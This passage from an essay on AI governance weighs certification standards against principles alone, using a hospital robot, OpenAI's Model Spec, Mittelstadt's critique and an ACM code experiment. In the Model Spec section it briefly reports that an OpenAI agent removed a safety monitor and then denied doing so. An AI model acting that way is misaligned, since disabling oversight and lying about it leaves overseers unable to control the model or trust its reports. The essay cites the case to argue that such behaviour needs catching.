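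Counting failures of the robot's main controls would be more practical, as it is for checking the risk limit itself. At 0.5 failures per robot per year, about 1,400 robots would supply enough data in one year. (Both calculations are illustrative and assume that the companies are otherwise alike, so a real study would need more robots.) However, fewer failures of the main controls would not guarantee fewer injuries, because the backup may itself get worse. Certified companies might also look less safe because they log failures more carefully. Researchers would need every robot to record the same events automatically, whether or not its manufacturer was certified.

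Software updates would complicate even that study. The Danish researchers followed workplaces for three years after certification. A robot with monthly updates would go through 36 versions in that time, and one bad version could outweigh any benefit from better management. The Ontario researchers faced a similar problem when the pandemic began. In the first year, lost-time injuries among the earliest firms to enrol appeared to rise by 23% relative to other firms, but with COVID-19 cases removed they appeared to fall by 5%. Neither change was clearly distinguishable from chance. The researchers could remove COVID-19 claims because those claims had their own code. Removing harm caused by a faulty update would require incident records that include the software version.

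ISO/IEC 42001 is new enough that researchers could still plan a better study before most companies decide whether to adopt it. A health service that wanted its robot suppliers certified could randomly choose half of the willing ones and pay for them to start a year before the rest. It could then compare the two groups' robots during that year using the same automatic logs. Random selection would tend to spread careful companies across both groups, although the early group might still pass its audits without changing much.

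## Layered standards compared with principles alone

The workplace studies suggest that certification reduces injuries modestly at best, and it takes money and staff time. A hospital board could reasonably ask whether good judgement and a short statement of principles would do nearly as well.

### The case for principles

People can agree on principles quickly. G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's a month after ministers adopted them. By contrast, the EU's first harmonised standard on AI took more than three years from the Commission's request to its citation in October 2026.

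Principles also outlast detailed rules. The principle "safe and under human control" applies whether a robot uses laser scanners, cameras or whatever replaces them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives an example of detailed guidance going out of date. The Model Spec, a public document on how OpenAI's AI models should behave, advised earlier models to show their working on hard calculations, which newer models learn to do without the advice.

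A principle can apply to cases that no clause covers. Suppose the fire alarm sounds while the robot is in a doorway, and the robot stops because people are close to it, as its specification requires. A porter who knows only the stopping rule might leave it there, but one who understands that the rule exists to keep people safe will release the brakes and push the robot aside.

Principles also make value choices easier to see. Anyone can read the board's sentence and object that it omits privacy, but few patients would find a limit of 0.00025 serious injuries a year (the earlier illustrative figure) in an engineering file, or realise that choosing it was a moral decision.

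Principles can also guide practical work. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that, where formal standards are missing, internal auditors should assess a system against its developer's declared principles before release. *From What to How* (2019) argues that a shared framework of principles makes it easier for people to design AI together. But it also finds a large gap between principles and practice, which a lack of standardisation widens.

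### OpenAI's values and firm limits

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired most of its detailed style guidance, and style will now adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made the change because models need good judgement in situations that their instructions do not address.

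The Spec, however, combines principles with firm limits that users and developers cannot override, such as a ban on helping someone make a bomb, and a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models and from users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found these limits unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same. He notes that few people would disagree with the five values but that they frequently conflict. For example, care might seem to require stopping a user from sending an angry email she will regret, while human agency requires letting her send it. Under the Spec, the model may raise the concern but leaves the decision to her.

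OpenAI argued in March against relying on a short list of aims. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", it wrote, people would have no way to debate what a model should refuse to do, and the model would make all those decisions. OpenAI also published a set of test scenarios to measure how closely its models follow the Spec. It reported that its staff could often reach real consensus, especially after writing down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. Consensus of this kind takes longer to reach than agreement on five values, but it is more valuable.

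The Spec mainly governs a model's behaviour, not the company's, though it includes a few promises by OpenAI, such as not using system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. OpenAI uses its governance framework and systems such as Control Room, rather than the Spec, to decide who investigates an incident and how quickly staff must be able to halt a model.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. A week before the update, it disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Whatever values a company teaches its models, it also needs a way to catch behaviour like this.

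### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, and many had adopted ones that closely resemble the classic principles of medical ethics, such as preventing harm and respecting people's autonomy. Those principles have strongly influenced medicine, but Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that they may not work as well for AI, because AI development lacks four things that helped them work in medicine.

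Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and their fiduciary duties require them to put the patient's interests first. AI companies still largely lack an equivalent, since their main fiduciary duties are to their shareholders. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks to health, safety and rights, but not to act in a patient's best interests. Standards do not fill this gap either, since a robot manufacturer can make punctual delivery its main objective and still conform to ISO/IEC 42001.

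Medicine also has a long history of writing rules in response to its failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Mittelstadt finds no comparable tradition in AI development, whose practitioners come from many disciplines. The codes of ethics of the IEEE and the ACM (the Association for Computing Machinery) are short and contain little specific advice. This part of the argument applies better to chatbots than to robots, because engineers who design brakes and protective relays have decades of shared practice, much of it now in IEC 61508.

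AI development also lacked proven methods for putting principles into practice, whereas doctors have ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents to help them apply principles to particular cases. Mittelstadt adds that agreement on a principle does not justify the requirements people derive from it, so they have to defend each step separately. Everyone at the hospital may agree that the robot should be safe but disagree about whether 0.00025 serious injuries a year is safe enough.

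The number of assessment methods has grown since 2019. Agarwal and Nene list several, including ISO/IEC TS 4213 for assessing a model's classification accuracy and ISO/IEC 24029-2 for assessing how well neural networks withstand inputs designed to fool them. An engineer can use these to measure an error rate, but someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable and justify that decision.

The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose her licence and livelihood, but most software developers need no licence, and the ACM's strongest penalty is expulsion, which does not stop anyone from working. The difference has narrowed for companies, which now face fines under the AI Act and liability for defective software under EU law. Individual developers still rarely risk their careers by breaking a code of ethics.

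Mittelstadt's analogy with medicine shows that AI developers cannot count on principles working as they do in medicine, but it does not rule out other ways of making them work. A robot manufacturer with conscientious managers might follow its principles without any outside check, but a hospital could not easily tell it from a manufacturer that had published principles without following them.

His remedies also went beyond technical standards. He proposed licences for developers of high-risk AI and independent ethical audits. He also wanted AI ethics to address companies and their business models as well as the conduct of individual professionals. Management-system standards cover part of that last proposal because they assign duties to an organisation and its top managers, but they do not address whether the organisation should be selling the product at all.

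### An experiment with a code of ethics

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a published code changes people's decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others learned that it was based on the ACM's code, and saw a short version with access to the full text.

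All the participants then considered 11 ethical dilemmas, most of them based on news stories or real questions from an online forum for programmers. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one, the developer could download data to a personal hard drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the office. Of the professionals who saw the code, 5 of 49 chose the download, compared with 6 of 56 of the other professionals. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

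The experiment would probably have missed a modest effect, such as the code leading one developer in ten to make a better choice. By a rough calculation, groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points on a single question, and a lower chance after correcting for the 11 questions asked. The experiment also measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would do when facing a deadline.

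Participants in the comparison group had also read that their employer had strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether a specific code adds anything to a general appeal to ethics. It did not compare principles with no principles, or with an enforced standard.

Teaching developers about real incidents may be a better way to influence them. When students faced a dilemma resembling the Volkswagen emissions scandal, none of the 19 who recognised the story said they would build the cheating software, while some of the others said they would. The researchers had not randomly chosen who knew the story, so these students may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding gives some support to training staff with real incidents, such as the hospital's own near-misses.

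Other studies of codes have had mixed results. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that combines earlier results) which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. So a hospital that only displays its principles should not expect much from them. The benefits of certificates also seem to depend on how an organisation uses the standard.

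### The robot under each approach

Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, argue for using principles and standards together. Their roadmap links ethics to standards, regulation, responsible research and public engagement. In such an arrangement, principles inform the standards, designers and assessors work from the standards, and regulators can make some of them compulsory. Winfield and Jirotka want governance to be more inclusive, transparent and agile, mainly so that the public can trust robots and AI. But people can trust a certificate that deserves little trust, so the links also have to improve the robots themselves.

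The board's principle, "safe and under human control", sets no stopping distance. One engineer might decide that "safe" means stopping within 0.7 metres and another that it means 2 metres, and neither would have broken the principle. (The robot's figures are illustrative throughout.) Under layered standards, a named manager answers for the robot's risks, and a risk assessment leads to a limit of 1 backup failure in 200 demands. Engineers design a stop that meets the limit, and technicians test it every year and record the tests, so anyone who reads the record can see if one was missed.

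"Under human control" also becomes several requirements. If any member of staff may press the stop button, the nurse with the emergency trolley can stop the robot without asking permission. With spring-loaded brakes, the button can work even if the navigation software has crashed. Requiring the robot manager to approve software updates gives people some control over the robot's future behaviour, which a stop button does not provide.

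The requirements do not cover everything the sentence means. A robot could meet all of them and still frighten frail patients so much that they stay in bed, and many people would hesitate to call that safe. The hospital should therefore keep the sentence and use it to check the requirements, for example by asking patients once a year whether they feel safe in the corridors.

The two approaches also differ in what people can demand.

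| Who | With the board's sentence alone | With layered standards |
|---|---|---|
| The robot manager | Colleagues' goodwill | Resources, defined authority to withdraw the robot, and approval of updates |
| The engineer | A discussion of what "safe" means | A stopping distance, a failure limit and a schedule of tests |
| The auditor | An explanation of how the hospital interprets the sentence | Records, reasons for leaving out controls, and a correction when the hospital breaks a requirement |
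| The injured patient | Compensation, if she can prove her case in law | The same legal rights, with better evidence to support them |

The patient benefits least directly, because a voluntary standard gives her no new right to compensation. But her lawyer can ask for the incident log and test records, which a hospital that adopted only a written principle may never have kept.

An internal auditor could assess the robot against the board's sentence, as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* proposes, but she would first have to decide what counts as safe. If the hospital wrote down her criteria and reused them the next year, it would be starting its own standard without drawing on the experience of other hospitals and manufacturers.

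### The case against standards

Critics object that private committees make moral choices when they write standards. The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act borrowed its system of conformity assessment from product safety law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that, under this proposal, much of the real rule-making would happen in standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights. A later paper by a volunteer member of France's AI standards committee, *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes standardisation as a field for recording the technical state of the art rather than analysing human rights.

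Defenders can reply that the committees do not make the final decision. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025 and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. However, the Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with technical content that satisfies the law, and a moral choice, such as a stopping distance, can easily look like technical content.

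Relying on principles alone would not return these choices to the public, because someone at the manufacturer would still have to decide what "safe" means, probably without patients present. The draft of EN 18228 also leaves each provider to decide what risk is acceptable, and on that question the committee has arguably decided too little.

The second complaint concerns industry's influence. Corporate Europe Observatory told the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission pointed to a March 2025 questionnaire in which more than half of the experts in JTC 21, the European AI committee, were independent or came from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia. But the Commission has no official statistics, and the questionnaire's results are on a platform closed to the public. "Independent" experts may also include consultants with industry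 clients. Even an accurate headcount would not measure influence, because a company can pay an employee to attend every meeting while a charity sends a volunteer to a few.

Consumer, trade union and small-business groups also help write the standards. The Commission reports that the consumer body ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. The European Trade Union Confederation leads JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, and Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management. ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU pays for some of this participation. Its grants average €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 a year to the trade unions for all their work on standards, not just AI. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the cost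 and length of the process.

Corporate Europe Observatory also wants experts' affiliations published and consultants to name their clients. The Commission replies that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI companies, whose expertise the committee needs. This is a good argument against excluding experts with conflicts of interest, but not against requiring disclosure. If readers knew that a robot manufacturer's employee had drafted a clause on stopping distances, they could examine it more carefully, and the employee could still contribute.

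Principles are usually free to read, but many standards are not. EU case law has made it easier to obtain cited standards, but CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents within the standards system. The Commission argues that the court ruling on access does not cover drafts because they are not yet law. People can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, though by then the committee has settled much of the text.

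Developing standards faster can limit participation. Under CEN and CENELEC's emergency measures of October 2025, a small group took over the most delayed drafts, and if members skip the final vote, comments from the enquiry wait for the next edition. If a patients' group pointed out during the enquiry that a draft ignored wheelchair users, the committee could agree and still publish the text unchanged. Manufacturers could then rely on it once the Commission cited it.

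CEN-CENELEC responds that it consulted the groups representing consumers, workers and other interests, and that the working groups would see each draft before the enquiry. JTC 21 is also due to start on the next edition immediately after publication. Because providers needed something to work from, these safeguards make the shortcut defensible as an emergency measure, but not as routine practice. Principles avoid the delay partly by leaving each hospital and manufacturer to settle the hardest disagreements alone later.

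Standards and principles can both be reduced to box-ticking. This is the most familiar criticism of standards, and the Nimrod safety case shows how serious the problem can be. Mittelstadt reports that people also often follow codes of ethics in letter rather than spirit, or treat them as a checklist. Tests of the machine itself and unannounced visits are harder to satisfy with paperwork. Even paperwork has some value when it is specific. For example, if a technician signs for a brake test that she did not carry out, an auditor may catch her by comparing the date with the staff rota or the robot's log. But a hospital that stops thinking about its principles may leave no record to check.
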